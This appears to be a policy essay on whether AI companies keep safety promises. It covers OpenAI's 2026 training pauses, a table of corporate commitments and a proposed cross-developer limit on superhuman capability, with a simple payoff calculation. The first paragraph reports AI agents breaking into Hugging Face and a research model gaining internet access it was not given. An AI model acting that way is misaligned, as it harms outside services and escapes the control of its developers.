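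On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It now trains such models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for those 11 days would cost about $53 million, though OpenAI may have used them for other work. These pauses show that a leading developer can afford to stop for a short time, but not that it would stop for a year, and OpenAI decided when it was safe to resume.

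### What makes a promise last

| Promise | Specific? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition (IBM, Amazon, Microsoft) | Partly | Sometimes, from contracts and public records | Low | Apparently in force, read narrowly |
| Emotion inference (Microsoft) | Yes | Yes, by checking the product | Low | Apparently in force |
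| Weapons and surveillance (Google) | Partly | Rarely | Lost military work | Dropped in 2025 |
| Autonomous warfare and mass surveillance (Anthropic) | Partly | No, and nor could Anthropic | A large customer, perhaps billions in revenue | Kept, despite exclusion |
| Risk thresholds (Seoul signatories) | No | Rarely | Low so far | In force, but each company can revise its own |
| Unilateral pause (Anthropic) | Partly | Only with inside information | Falling behind rivals | Dropped in 2026 |

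How much a company had to give up to keep a promise explains whether the promise lasted better than its wording does. The promises that required little sacrifice lasted, but two of the three that required a lot did not. The third, Anthropic's limits on military use, lasted perhaps because the company had told its customers and employees that such limits were the reason it existed. These six cases were chosen because they were famous, and they are not enough to prove a general rule.

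On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, possibly measured by perplexity. No developer would pass a limit without showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

An agreement helps because stopping together is cheaper than stopping alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause is worth $3 billion to a company if its rivals also pause, because of the lower risk of disaster, and costs it $9 billion if they carry on. If p is the chance that the rivals pause, then pausing is worthwhile when

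p × 3 > (1 − p) × 9

which means that p must be above 75%. A company might do better still by cheating while the others waited, so each would need some way to check on the rest. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also need the government's permission under antitrust law.

The proposal had no signatories, agreed thresholds or inspectors when Altman and Brockman made it, so nobody can yet say whether it would survive competition. It could also fail under government pressure. If the Pentagon wanted a model over the limit, the developers would face the choice Anthropic faced in February, and under the appeals court's ruling the Pentagon could exclude any company that refused.
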